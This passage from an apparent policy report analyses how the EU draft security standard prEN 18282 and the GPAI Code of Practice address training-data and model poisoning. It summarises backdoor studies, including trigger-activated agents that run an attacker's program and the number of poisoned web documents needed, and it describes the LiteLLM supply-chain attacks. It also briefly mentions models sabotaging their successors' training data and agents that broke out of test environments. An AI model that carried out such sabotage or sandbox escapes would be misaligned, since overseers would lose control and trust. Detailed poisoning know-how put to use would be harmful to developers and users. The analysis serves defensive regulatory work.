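The difference also affects testing. Under subclause 11.6, on confidentiality testing, a provider could have someone repeat the calculation by Carlini and colleagues on its own service to see whether it reveals the size of the model's internal state. That test needs only a customer account and a modest budget. To test for exfiltration, a red team would have to try stolen passwords, forgotten backups and the doors of the data centre. The draft has a heading for red-team testing (11.8), but if conventional cybersecurity is outside the draft's scope, testers could comply with that subclause without trying any of these.

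## Does the draft cover tampering with training?

The draft standard's definitions cover most kinds of tampering with training and nearly every part of the training pipeline, meaning the data, code, machines, checkpoints and people that produce a model. The Code has much less on the subject. It is harder to tell how well the draft would protect a systemic-risk model, because its measures are not public and some obvious measures suit a small dataset much better than text from the whole web.

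### Three kinds of tampering

The sample from iTeh Standards defines data poisoning as manipulating the data used to train a model. For example, someone might post hundreds of forum answers that recommend an unsafe program, hoping that a model will learn to recommend it too. The definition also covers data a model looks up while running. The draft counts fine-tuning data as training data, so the definition includes later rounds of training.

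Model poisoning means intentionally manipulating the model itself, for instance its parameters, architecture, training process or a pre-trained component. A note adds that this can introduce a backdoor. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase, and then does what the attacker wants.

The scope clause describes model poisoning more narrowly than the definition does. Like Article 15(5), it mentions only "pre-trained components used in training", and a company that trains a systemic-risk model from scratch may not use any. But the clause says only what the measures "include", so its list need not be complete, and the wider definition probably applies.

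In a model deserialization attack, code hidden in a model runs when someone loads it. That code can take over the machine without changing the model's answers.

### Where could an attacker interfere?

A developer of a general-purpose model first collects data, mostly from the web. During pre-training, the model learns to predict this text, and the developer regularly saves the weights in files called checkpoints. The developer then fine-tunes the model on a smaller set of examples and uses reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. After evaluating the model, the developer releases it as a download or a hosted service.

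The table shows which of the three definitions apply at each stage and what Appendix 4 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* offers. The definitions cover only alteration. The draft treats theft separately and probably leaves the copying of files from a provider's own machines to conventional cybersecurity.

| Stage | What an attacker could alter or take | Draft's definitions | Code's Appendix 4 |
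|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Plant documents on websites; copy private datasets | Data poisoning | Checks of training data for tampering |
| Pre-training | Change the training code or settings; copy the code | Model poisoning | General security; an objective against sabotage, but no listed measure for code |
| Checkpoints | Edit or swap the weights, or hide code in the file; copy the weights | Model poisoning; model deserialization attack | Access control and encryption, but no check that the weights are unchanged |
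| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Plant false examples or ratings; change the program that scores answers; copy the examples | Data poisoning for examples and ratings; model poisoning for the scoring program | Checks of training data; general security |
| Evaluation | Remove questions that would expose a backdoor, or falsify results; copy the questions | None clearly | General security only |
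| Release | Swap the published file; change documents the model looks up; copy hosted weights | Model poisoning; model deserialization attack; data poisoning for the documents | Access control for hosted weights; nothing once the weights are public |

The clearest gap is in evaluation. The draft defines testing data as data for an independent evaluation of a system, and someone who tampers with it makes a bad model look good without changing the model. A provider could still list its test questions as an asset, since the draft's general definition of an attack includes altering an asset. Appendix 3 of the Code requires evaluations to be reproducible, so an evaluator who repeated a test with clean questions might notice the problem, but that requirement is meant to ensure good science, not to stop sabotage.

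Much of the Code's protection against checkpoint theft also helps against tampering, because people who cannot reach the weights cannot change them. It also calls for background checks on employees who might get "read or write access". Other defences against theft, such as limits on outgoing data, don't help against tampering. These limits slow down a thief who has to move terabytes, but an intruder can edit a few weights where they are stored without sending anything out.

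### How many poisoned documents does an attacker need?

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half of the models had about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The other 36, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, had half or double that amount. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through this text. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens. They wanted the model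 to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and write normally otherwise.

The attack worked on every model size tested with 250 documents, but not with 100. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. An increase of 50 meant noticeably worse text, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The larger model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text, but this did not noticeably weaken the attack. If an attacker had needed to poison 0.1% of the training data, as previously assumed, the largest model would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length.

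Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

The pre-training result has important limits. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and the largest model was far smaller than the most capable models of 2026. The researchers put the documents directly into the training data, so they did not test whether an outsider could get them there. They also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the fine-tuning and safety training that normally follow. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. *Compositional Threat Analysis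 of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that the result makes such attacks more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

### Can planted text reach the training data?

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment planted on a website would end up in a training set. They simulated the comments instead of posting them on real sites.

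The researchers examined about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, and found comments on 3.4% of them. Of the comments planted on those pages, 71.9% survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of the surviving comments also passed the filters that remove unsuitable or low-quality text. Multiplying the three figures gives a chance of about 0.13% that a planted comment could get through both steps on a page chosen at random.

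At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 documents into the training set. An attacker who tried only pages with comments would need about 6,300, assuming all of them accepted the post. Automated posting could handle either number.

Some developers have a model rewrite their training text. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the gibberish type of poison but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims. The gibberish attack, which has the best evidence for needing only 250 documents, is therefore also one of the easier attacks to remove.

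### Do backdoors survive later training?

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then turned each model into an agent that runs commands on a user's computer, using clean data for fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program whenever a file path contained a certain company's name.

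The 4-billion-parameter agent gave the malicious command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of the test requests with the trigger. It almost never did so without the trigger. The most effective poisoned documents were ordinary-looking texts, such as technical notes, that stated the rule as a fact. Documents that showed an assistant obeying the trigger in a conversation succeeded for only 3.2% of requests.

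This attack needed far more poisoned documents than the gibberish one. A poisoning rate of 0.1% meant about 500,000 documents. When the researchers tried 2,500 documents, with a rare string of characters as the trigger, the agent gave the command for only 1.4% of requests. This result, from a single training run, shows that a backdoor can survive at a very low rate, but it doesn't show that 250 documents are enough for every behaviour an attacker might want.

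The evidence on model size is mixed. Hu and colleagues found that success rose with size, from 13.1% for the smallest model to 92.7% for the largest. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over a competitor, without a trigger, and found that larger models lost more of it in fine-tuning. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. Perhaps ordinary fine-tuning changes a general preference more easily than a response to a rare trigger. Neither team tested models close to the size of those with systemic risk.

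Reinforcement learning doesn't reliably remove a backdoor either. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that, in one 30-billion-parameter model, the attack's success rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning on clean tasks. It is unclear what caused the increase or whether it would happen again.

An attacker can also poison the later stages of training directly. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) compared three of them and found fine-tuning the easiest target, where about 50 poisoned examples had a large effect. Training on human ratings was the hardest, because the attacker had to poison both the data and the separate model that learns to predict the ratings.

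### What happened to LiteLLM?

These experiments show what is possible, but publicly reported attacks on AI software have mostly worked differently. LiteLLM is a free software library that lets applications switch between models from different companies. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise* (2026), it had more than 95 million downloads a month.

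On 24 March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the main public collection of Python software. These versions stole passwords and cloud keys from the computers that ran them. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) links the attack to a maintainer's compromised account. Five days earlier, the group used a similar method against Trivy, a tool companies use to look for security weaknesses.

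Attackers got into LiteLLM again on 21 October. *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (The Hacker News, 2026) traces this attack to a master key that nobody had revoked. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attackers used stolen access tokens to both submit and approve the malicious software. *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)* (Neely, 2026) cites the maintainers as saying that their own release system built, signed and published the malicious version, which stayed online for about two hours.

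The reported damage in both cases was stolen credentials, not a poisoned model. The OECD's incident monitor nevertheless classes the March attack as an AI incident (*Malicious LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromises AI Developer Systems*, 2026). The attack doesn't meet the draft's definition of model poisoning, because nobody changed a model, or of a model deserialization attack, because the malicious code was in an ordinary software package. It probably falls under conventional cybersecurity, which the draft leaves out.

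Stealing a key from a model developer could be the first step towards tampering with its model. Suppose an engineer's computer holds a key to the storage where the company keeps its checkpoints. Someone who steals the key might be able to replace a checkpoint, which would be model poisoning. The draft would cover the poisoning but perhaps not the weakness that made it possible.

Some standard precautions would not have stopped the October attack. The file would have passed a signature check because the official release system had signed it. The Code asks for regular software updates, but a company that installed every update immediately could have installed this one. Waiting a day would have been safer in this case, although delaying a genuine security update is also risky.

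### Is the draft stronger than the Code on tampering?

The draft arguably does cover tampering with training. Two of the five rows in clause 10 are about integrity, meaning that nobody has improperly changed the data or the model. These two rows have ten subclauses over about five pages, and clause 11 adds a separate test for resistance to poisoning. By contrast, the Code's Commitment 6 concerns unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft, and only one of the 25 objectives in the Code's Appendix 4 explicitly concerns sabotage.

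The Code does have more on tampering than Commitment 6 suggests:

- Appendix 4.4 requires signatories to reduce the risk of "sabotage to model training and use" by checking training data for signs of tampering.
- Measure 3.1 gives reviews of training data for poisoning as one way to gather information about a systemic risk.
- Measure 5.1 gives filtering and cleaning training data as an example of a safety mitigation.

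Only the check in Appendix 4.4, or an equivalent, is required. The other two are examples that a provider can choose not to use.

Appendix 4.4 also deals specifically with insiders. A stranger who plants comments on websites is not an insider and never gains access to the company's systems. A check of the training data might still catch the comments, but the stranger doesn't fit the heading or the stated aim of Commitment 6. The ten professionals whom every signatory must plan for could easily afford such a campaign, yet the Code's provisions mainly address the risk that they break in. The draft's definition of data poisoning clearly covers the stranger.

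The Code goes further than the draft by explicitly mentioning sabotage by models. For instance, a model used to write training examples for its successor might insert some that weaken the successor's safeguards. The draft defines data poisoning as the work of an "attacker", and the public text contains no instruction for providers to count their own models as attackers.

The draft therefore covers more ways to tamper with a model than the Code does, particularly data poisoning by outsiders, but that doesn't prove it gives more protection. The best defences against someone who edits checkpoints or training code include access control, secure storage and a second person's approval for every change. These are mostly conventional measures. The Code requires several of them, and it has more public detail than the draft on restricting access to the model. The draft's subclause 10.2 might require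 similar measures, such as comparing each checkpoint with a trusted record, but its headings do not show this.

### From one dataset to the whole web

The measures in clause 10 are easiest to picture for a limited dataset. A company that trains a recruitment tool on 20,000 past applications knows where each one came from, so it can delete false ones and retrain the tool.

Nobody can examine a general-purpose model's training data in this way. Souly and colleagues trained their largest model on 260 billion tokens, or roughly 195 billion words. Reading nonstop at 250 words a minute, one person would need almost 1,500 years to finish them, and the most capable models are trained on far more.

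Developers have to rely on automatic filters instead. Hu and colleagues argue that these would have to catch nearly all the poisoned documents, because attackers need so few and can make them look like ordinary prose. This seems too pessimistic for the gibberish attack. If a filter caught 99% of the poisoned documents, an attacker who needed 250 in the training set would need 25,000 to reach the filter. At the rate Graf and colleagues estimated, that would mean trying about 19 million random pages instead of 190,000. So an imperfect filter can still be useful. But the 99% figure is invented, and a filter that recognises gibberish may miss a plausible technical note.

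General-purpose models are also harder to test for tampering. The recruitment company knows what its tool is for and what a reasonable ranking looks like, so it can score the same set of CVs after every update. A general-purpose model has no comparable test set. Hu and colleagues found that their poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so a developer would have to guess the trigger to detect the backdoor.

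Measuring a model's overall performance can reveal other kinds of damage. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) examines how general performance declines as the share of bad data grows. A developer can measure this decline without knowing a trigger. The experiments used larger shares of poison than researchers normally use for backdoors.

The recruitment company could test its defences by deliberately poisoning a copy of its data and retraining, but this is hardly an option for the developer of a systemic-risk model when a training run costs tens of millions of dollars. The developer would have to test smaller models instead, and the conflicting results on model size make it hard to know what those tests would show about the full model.

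The cost of training also makes it much harder to "resolve" an attack. Starting again from clean data could take months. Continued training on clean text is cheaper but may leave part of the backdoor in place. Hu and colleagues suggest concentrating on what the agent does, for example by running it in a sandbox, limiting its permissions and asking a person to confirm risky commands. These precautions work even if nobody knows the trigger, and they resemble the draft's "control" measures. But the company that builds the agent, rather than the one that trained the model, often has to apply them.

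### When training continues after release

Many developers keep training a model after its release. If they train it on customers' conversations, an attacker can poison the data just by using the service. The draft's definition of data poisoning covers this, and each round of training would be an obvious trigger for a new test under subclause 11.2. The recruitment tool would then need four tests a year, but a developer that updates a large model every week would need a quicker test for minor updates and a fuller one for major ones.

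Under Measure 7.6 of the Code, further post-training can require a provider to update its Model Report. If the provider triggers an update by deliberately changing the model, it must complete a full systemic risk assessment before making the new version available. The assessment includes tests of what the model can do and how it tends to behave, but it could still miss a backdoor.

Customers may also fine-tune a general-purpose model. Suppose 5,000 companies fine-tune the same one for recruitment. Under the draft, the original model is a pre-trained component of each company's tool, so each company would have to consider whether someone had poisoned it. None of them can inspect the developer's training data, and fine-tuning might not remove a backdoor. They can check that they received the file the developer published, but not whether the model in it was already poisoned.

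## What legal use can a model provider make of the standard today?

Following prEN 18282 gives a model provider no presumption of conformity with Article 55, and that will probably not change when the Commission cites the finished standard in the Official Journal. A provider can still use the draft as supporting evidence of good security. The standard will apply directly to any high-risk system built on the provider's model.

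### Why is there no presumption?

The AI Act allows harmonised standards for general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems under Article 40(1) (European Union, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*). If a model complies with a cited standard, authorities presume that it meets the obligations in Sections 2 and 3 of Chapter V, including those in Article 55. Article 55(2) repeats this presumption for models with systemic risk. Under both provisions, the presumption applies only "to the extent that" the standard covers the obligations.

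The Commission's request, which concerns high-risk systems, is the best guide to what prEN 18282 will cover. In a recital, the Commission restates Article 40 but leaves out general-purpose models and mentions only the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. It also tells CEN and CENELEC which parts of the Act to keep in mind from the start, "in particular" Chapters I, IV and IX, but does not list Chapter V, which contains the duties for models.

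Annex ZA of the draft, which links the standard's clauses to the law, almost certainly maps them to Article 15(5) and not to Article 55. The sample from iTeh Standards gives only the annex's title, which names no article but refers to the "essential requirements" of the Act that the standard aims to cover. The request uses that term for Articles 9 to 15, while Article 40 uses "obligations" for the duties of model providers.

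Annex ZA is informative, so it does not require a provider to do anything. It matters legally because the Commission has to check whether a standard satisfies the requirements it aims to cover, and needs the annex to know which requirements those are.

A model provider therefore gets no presumption of conformity, even for a control identical to one in the standard. Suppose the finished standard requires a digital signature check before any model file is loaded, and both a company with a recruitment tool and the developer of a systemic-risk model do this check. An authority that thinks the check is too weak for the recruitment tool has to prove it, whereas the developer has to convince the AI Office that the same check is good enough for its model.

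Treating them differently makes sense because the Commission will have compared the standard with the legal requirement for high-risk systems, where a tampered model might produce unfair rankings. Nobody will have assessed whether the same check is enough for a model that a foreign intelligence service wants to sabotage.

The company with the recruitment tool has no presumption of conformity yet either, because the standard is still a draft. The cover of the draft in iTeh Standards' sample states that the document "is not a European Standard" and may change without notice.

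### Could "cover" have a wider meaning?

A model provider could argue that a standard covers an obligation whenever following the standard achieves what the obligation requires, whatever the drafters intended. Article 40(1) doesn't expressly require the Commission to have requested the standard for that obligation. It also gives legal effect to "parts" of standards, so a provider could rely on a few suitable clauses. The draft's definition of "provider" includes companies that develop general-purpose models.

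The definition is weak support, because the committee copied it from the Act. Its mention of a general-purpose model refers to the draft's entry for any AI model, which a note describes as part of an AI system. Principle 1 opens the draft to systems that are not high-risk, but it doesn't help much either because it does not mention standalone models. A developer could apply the draft to its own chatbot, since a chatbot is a system, but Article 15(5) imposes no duty on a chatbot that isn't high-risk, so the developer would gain no presumption of conformity.

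A stronger objection is that, for citation, the Commission assesses a standard against the requirements it aims to cover, which here are those of Article 15(5). On the wider reading, a provider could shift the burden of proof for an obligation that nobody had considered when drafting or assessing the standard. In its questions and answers, the Commission also describes the standards now in development as focused "specifically on high-risk AI systems".

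The Court of Justice could settle the point, but only after a standard has been cited in the Official Journal. Even a provider that won would gain little, because the draft excludes conventional cybersecurity. The provider might have a presumption of conformity for its defences against data poisoning, but it would still have to prove that its access control, encryption and data centre security were adequate.

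### The draft as evidence

Until a harmonised standard for models exists, Article 55(2) gives a provider of a model with systemic risk two ways to show compliance. It can rely on a code of practice or demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

A company that has signed the Code could cite the draft in its Model Report, most usefully on subjects the Code covers in little detail, such as data poisoning by outsiders. If the company has replaced one of the Code's measures with its own, tests that follow the draft might help show that the replacement is equally effective.

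A company that hasn't signed the Code has more to prove, because it must also justify its choice of benchmark. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects providers to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". If he is right, the Code is in practice the benchmark for everyone, although the Act only requires compliance with Article 55. A company that had rejected the Code would then still have to show that it could keep out attackers like the ten professionals with €1 million described in the Code, and the draft standard could provide only a small part of that evidence.

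A finished standard would be fair evidence that a measure is accepted good practice, because under the request, harmonised standards must take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art. The Commission defines this as technical capability that rests on consolidated findings and that specialists accept as good practice. The definition doesn't necessarily include experimental research, and some of the defences that the most capable models need may still be experimental.

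The draft is weaker evidence than the finished standard would be, since comments from the enquiry could still change it. The AI Office would also learn very little from a bare statement that a provider follows prEN 18282, because providers probably set their own pass marks and may replace some techniques. To convince the office, a provider would have to hand over its pass marks, the attacks its testers tried, the results and its reasons for replacing any technique.

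*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain argue that the AI Office has to take too much on trust, because the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. The organisations call on the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims, including evaluation results.

The AI Office could also use the finished standard against a provider. If a small company has to test its recruitment tool for resistance to poisoning, the developer of a systemic-risk model would struggle to explain why it had not done the same.

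### What has the AI Office asked for?

According to Mätzler, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, about three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the duties on model providers. Two days later, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. She said the Commission wanted to make sure developers had good cybersecurity and protected the physical infrastructure of their models well, and above all to know how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model.

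The Commission also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators, what they do with external safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

About ten companies received the questions about security and about twenty received those about copyright, according to Virkkunen's figures in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko"*. Euractiv gives more than 30 for copyright alone. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) gives the Commission's total for both subjects as "more than thirty". That fits TVN24's figures better than Euractiv's. Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026) reports that Virkkunen later named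 OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients and mentioned several Chinese companies.

Each letter was titled "Simple request for information", but the AI Office can follow it with stronger steps. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documents it needs to check compliance with Articles 53 and 55. If these are insufficient, it can evaluate the model under Article 92. A company that doesn't answer can receive a second request and then a fine, according to Euractiv. The fine for inadequate security can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

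All the companies had answered by 9 November, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. On 6 November, the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the agents that had broken out of their test environments. It asked how many incidents there had been, which ones affected Europe, which models caused them and how the companies had corrected their practices. Companies have to report such incidents, and Virkkunen said they had. But the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, as ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports, and still had no overall picture. According to Uuk, the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

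A developer could answer very few of these questions with prEN 18282, since most concern conventional cybersecurity or agents that were themselves the threat. Adversarial tests under clause 11 might be relevant to the questions about outside evaluation. But TVN24 reports that the Commission sent its own guidance on outside evaluation with the requests, and a developer would do better to follow that guidance.

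It is also unclear how far the Act applies before a model's release. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Commission's security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, but that some lawyers argue the research exemption puts testing out of the Act's reach.

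If the lawyers are right, the cybersecurity duty might not protect a finished model in the weeks before its release, when nobody else has a copy and a thief would gain most. Recital 115 is evidence against their reading, because it lists "unauthorised releases" among the things to guard against, which makes most sense for a model its developer has not yet released. Their argument is also weaker for a model already on sale when its developer tests it.

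### A hiring tool on someone else's model

The standard has a more direct use when a systemic-risk model is a component of a high-risk system. Suppose the company with the recruitment tool has no copy of the model, so the tool sends each CV over the internet to the developer's servers and gets back a score and a short summary.

If the Commission has cited the standard by 2 December 2027, when Article 15(5) starts to apply to recruitment tools, the company can follow it and benefit from the presumption. The standard applies to the tool as a whole, so the company has to consider attacks on a model that it can use but cannot inspect. The table gives examples for each kind of attack in clause 10.

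| Attack | What the company can show | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | That it checks the hiring results and documents it supplies to the model | What the developer trained the model on, and how it filtered the data |
| Model poisoning | That it scores a fixed set of CVs regularly and looks for changes | Whether someone altered the weights on the developer's servers |
| Evasion and prompt injection | That it removes hidden text and tests pairs of CVs with and without it | How the developer trained the model to resist, and which attacks work on other products |
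| Confidentiality attacks | That it limits each account's queries and hides exact scores | Whether someone has copied the weights or is extracting the model through another account |
| Model flaws | That it tests unusual layouts and languages | The model's internal design, and weaknesses the developer already knows about |

Some of these gaps matter more than others. The company can measure prompt injection fairly well from outside, because it needs only CVs and an account. It has almost no chance of finding a backdoor whose trigger it doesn't know. It would also have no warning if a thief used stolen weights to perfect an attack.

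A more ordinary problem is that the developer can update the model after the company has tested it. Suppose that in January the company submits 500 pairs of CVs and finds that hidden text never moves an applicant by more than two places. If the developer changes the model on its servers in February, those results prove little about the new version, but the company may not know that it needs to repeat the test.

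### What must the developer hand over?

Article 53 has applied to model providers since August 2025. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) quotes the Commission's summary that providers must document "certain information" and give it to authorities or downstream providers. A downstream provider is a company that builds a system on someone else's model, such as the company with the hiring tool.

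Article 53(1)(b) requires the documentation to give such companies a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, and to enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. Annex XII sets the minimum content, which includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, architecture and number of parameters, the formats it accepts and the technical means of integrating it. Where applicable, the documentation must also include information about the type and origin of the training data.

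Annex XII has no entry for security tests, so a developer could complete every item on it without revealing how often prompt injections succeed. The hiring company could argue that Annex XII is only a minimum, and that the company can't meet Article 15(5) without such results. That is a reasonable reading of Article 53, but the article also protects trade secrets and confidential business information. The developer could also reasonably worry that a precise description of its filters would help people get past them.

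Article 25(4) goes further by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a component to make a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the system's provider needs to comply fully with the Act. The exception for free and open-source components does not cover general-purpose models, which confirms that the rule is meant to apply to models, including free ones. However, it is hard to see how a developer would sign an agreement with everyone who downloads its weights.

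The hiring company can't rely on Article 25 until December 2027. The article is in Section 3 of Chapter III, and Legal 500 notes that the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties in that section along with the others for high-risk systems. The company needs the information earlier, to design and test its tool. Until December 2027, it has Article 53 and whatever it can negotiate.

The draft could be useful in that negotiation, because it gives both sides the same list of attacks and tests. The hiring company might ask the developer for:

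- notice before each change to the model, with access to the old version while it repeats its tests
- results of tests for poisoning and prompt injection, including what the testers assumed an attacker would know
- details of who can read the CVs on the developer's servers and how long the developer keeps them
- a prompt warning if someone steals the weights or finds a hidden instruction that works on many products

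A developer with 5,000 such customers could prepare most of this once and send it to all of them. It could keep the details of its filters secret and share an independent tester's results instead. Customers will need evidence that fits the standard's structure, which is probably the best reason for a model provider to study the draft now.

The presumption would still apply only to the company that sells the hiring tool. The developer could reuse the same test results in its Model Report, but the AI Office would weigh them as ordinary evidence.

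### When the developer sells the tool itself

A developer that builds the hiring tool on its own model has both duties and all the information an outside company would lack. According to Mondaq, the AI Office supervises systems built by the same company or group as the underlying model, while national authorities supervise most others. The AI Office would therefore see both of the developer's files and could easily notice if the developer had described its tests differently in them. If an outside company built the tool, a national authority would examine the tool and the AI Office would examine the model.

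A developer can also become involved without anyone building a hiring tool. An employer might paste CVs into an ordinary chatbot and tell it to rank the applicants. Under Article 25(1), someone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over its provider's duties. The employer could therefore owe the cybersecurity duty of Article 15(5) for the chatbot.

Article 25(2) then requires the chatbot's original provider to cooperate and supply the necessary information, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A developer that rules out recruitment in its terms of use can probably avoid this duty. The employer would then have the provider's duties but no right under Article 25(2) to the developer's help.

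## Could the standard be extended to systemic-risk models?

A standard for systemic-risk models could reuse much of prEN 18282, but it would need large additions. The table shows what an extension would keep, adapt and add.

| | Element | What it would mean for a systemic-risk model |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | The steps from circumstances and assets to tests and documentation | The provider applies them to the model, its training pipeline and every place that holds the weights |
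| Keep | Descriptions of data poisoning, model poisoning and extraction | No change, because the techniques are the same |
| Keep | The types of test and the events that trigger a new one | A quick test for small updates and a full one for large updates |
| Adapt | Definitions that depend on "intended use" | They refer to the developer's specification and the Code's systemic risks |
| Adapt | The definition of model theft | Separate entries for exfiltration and extraction |
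| Adapt | Risk assessment and acceptance criteria | They count harm to society, across all products that contain the model |
| Add | Attacker classes | A minimum attacker with a stated team, budget and time |
| Add | Custody of the weights | A register of copies, encryption, control of keys and access, limits on outgoing data |
| Add | Insiders | Employees, contractors and the company's own models |
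| Add | Physical security | Data centres, equipment and visitors |
| Add | Independent review | Outside experts test the security and give the AI Office their results |

The changes under "keep" and "adapt" are mostly editorial. The additions are nearly all conventional cybersecurity, which the committee deliberately left out of the draft.

Some of the additions also don't look like product requirements. The European Commission described its checklist for assessing AI standards in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. One criterion is that requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not a company's "competence or resources". Encrypting weights might count as a product property, but background checks on engineers would not.

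The criterion can't be absolute, because the Commission has cited EN 18286, which covers how a provider manages quality. The AI Act requires quality management, just as it requires physical protection for systemic-risk models, so drafters could argue for the same treatment. They would be safer if the Commission stated this explicitly in its request.

### Who wants a standard for models?

In May 2025, the chair of JTC 21 described the committee's standards as "currently distinct" from the Code and expected a request for model standards based on the Code in the second half of the year (Hallensleben, 2025, *Harmonised standards for the AI Act in the European and OECD context*). That July, an EU advisory forum endorsed a recommendation for the 2026 standards programme that included general-purpose AI, according to the trade union confederation ETUC's bulletin on the committee's work, *Artificial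 Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, reported for the news service MLex that by November the Commission had decided to test the Code first and start on standards only after feedback from practice. Companies could therefore lack legal certainty until at least 2030.

Later statements fit this position, although none deals directly with a security standard for models:

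- An internal Commission note made enforcement against model providers a priority for 2026 and gave codes of practice a lower one, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The note was about secondary legislation, so it is only weak evidence on standards.
- The EU's standards programme for 2026 has artificial intelligence at the top of its five priorities, as CEN and CENELEC (2026) noted in April. That priority could be met entirely through standards for high-risk systems.
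- The European Commission's *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, of July 2026, promises more capacity to evaluate models before they reach the market. The Commission's summary of the plan doesn't mention a standard for protecting models.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public request for model standards. No large developer seems to have publicly called for or opposed a harmonised standard on model security. The three civil society groups behind the open letter on enforcement asked for more capacity to verify providers' claims. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, has complained that a few large companies dominate the standards process.

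Nobody appears to have publicly proposed extending prEN 18282 to models or pairing it with a conventional security standard, so the assessment of both options below is this report's own.

### A revision or second part of prEN 18282

The same working group could write a second part of the standard to cover models, building on its existing vocabulary and method. A company that sells a hiring tool built on its own model could then meet its duties for both the tool and the model with one risk assessment process and one set of test reports.

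The second part would not have to delay the first. JTC 21 has already split its trustworthiness standard in two because the work on human oversight, transparency and logging was further along than the work on accuracy and robustness.

There is also a precedent for adding model-specific practices to a general standard. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) builds on two general frameworks for managing AI risk, one American and one international, and adds practices for developers of the largest models, including protecting model weights.

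The main objection to extending the standard is legal. The Commission's request covers only high-risk systems, and the standards must focus primarily on the hazards specific to those systems. JTC 21 could write a part on models without a request, but that part would be an ordinary European standard and could not give a presumption of conformity.

The committee might not be allowed to start work on an extension. In September 2025, the technical board of CEN and CENELEC postponed all new AI proposals not directly linked to the Commission's request. According to ETUC's November edition, the pause lasts until the requested standards have been through their enquiries and the working groups have dealt with the comments.

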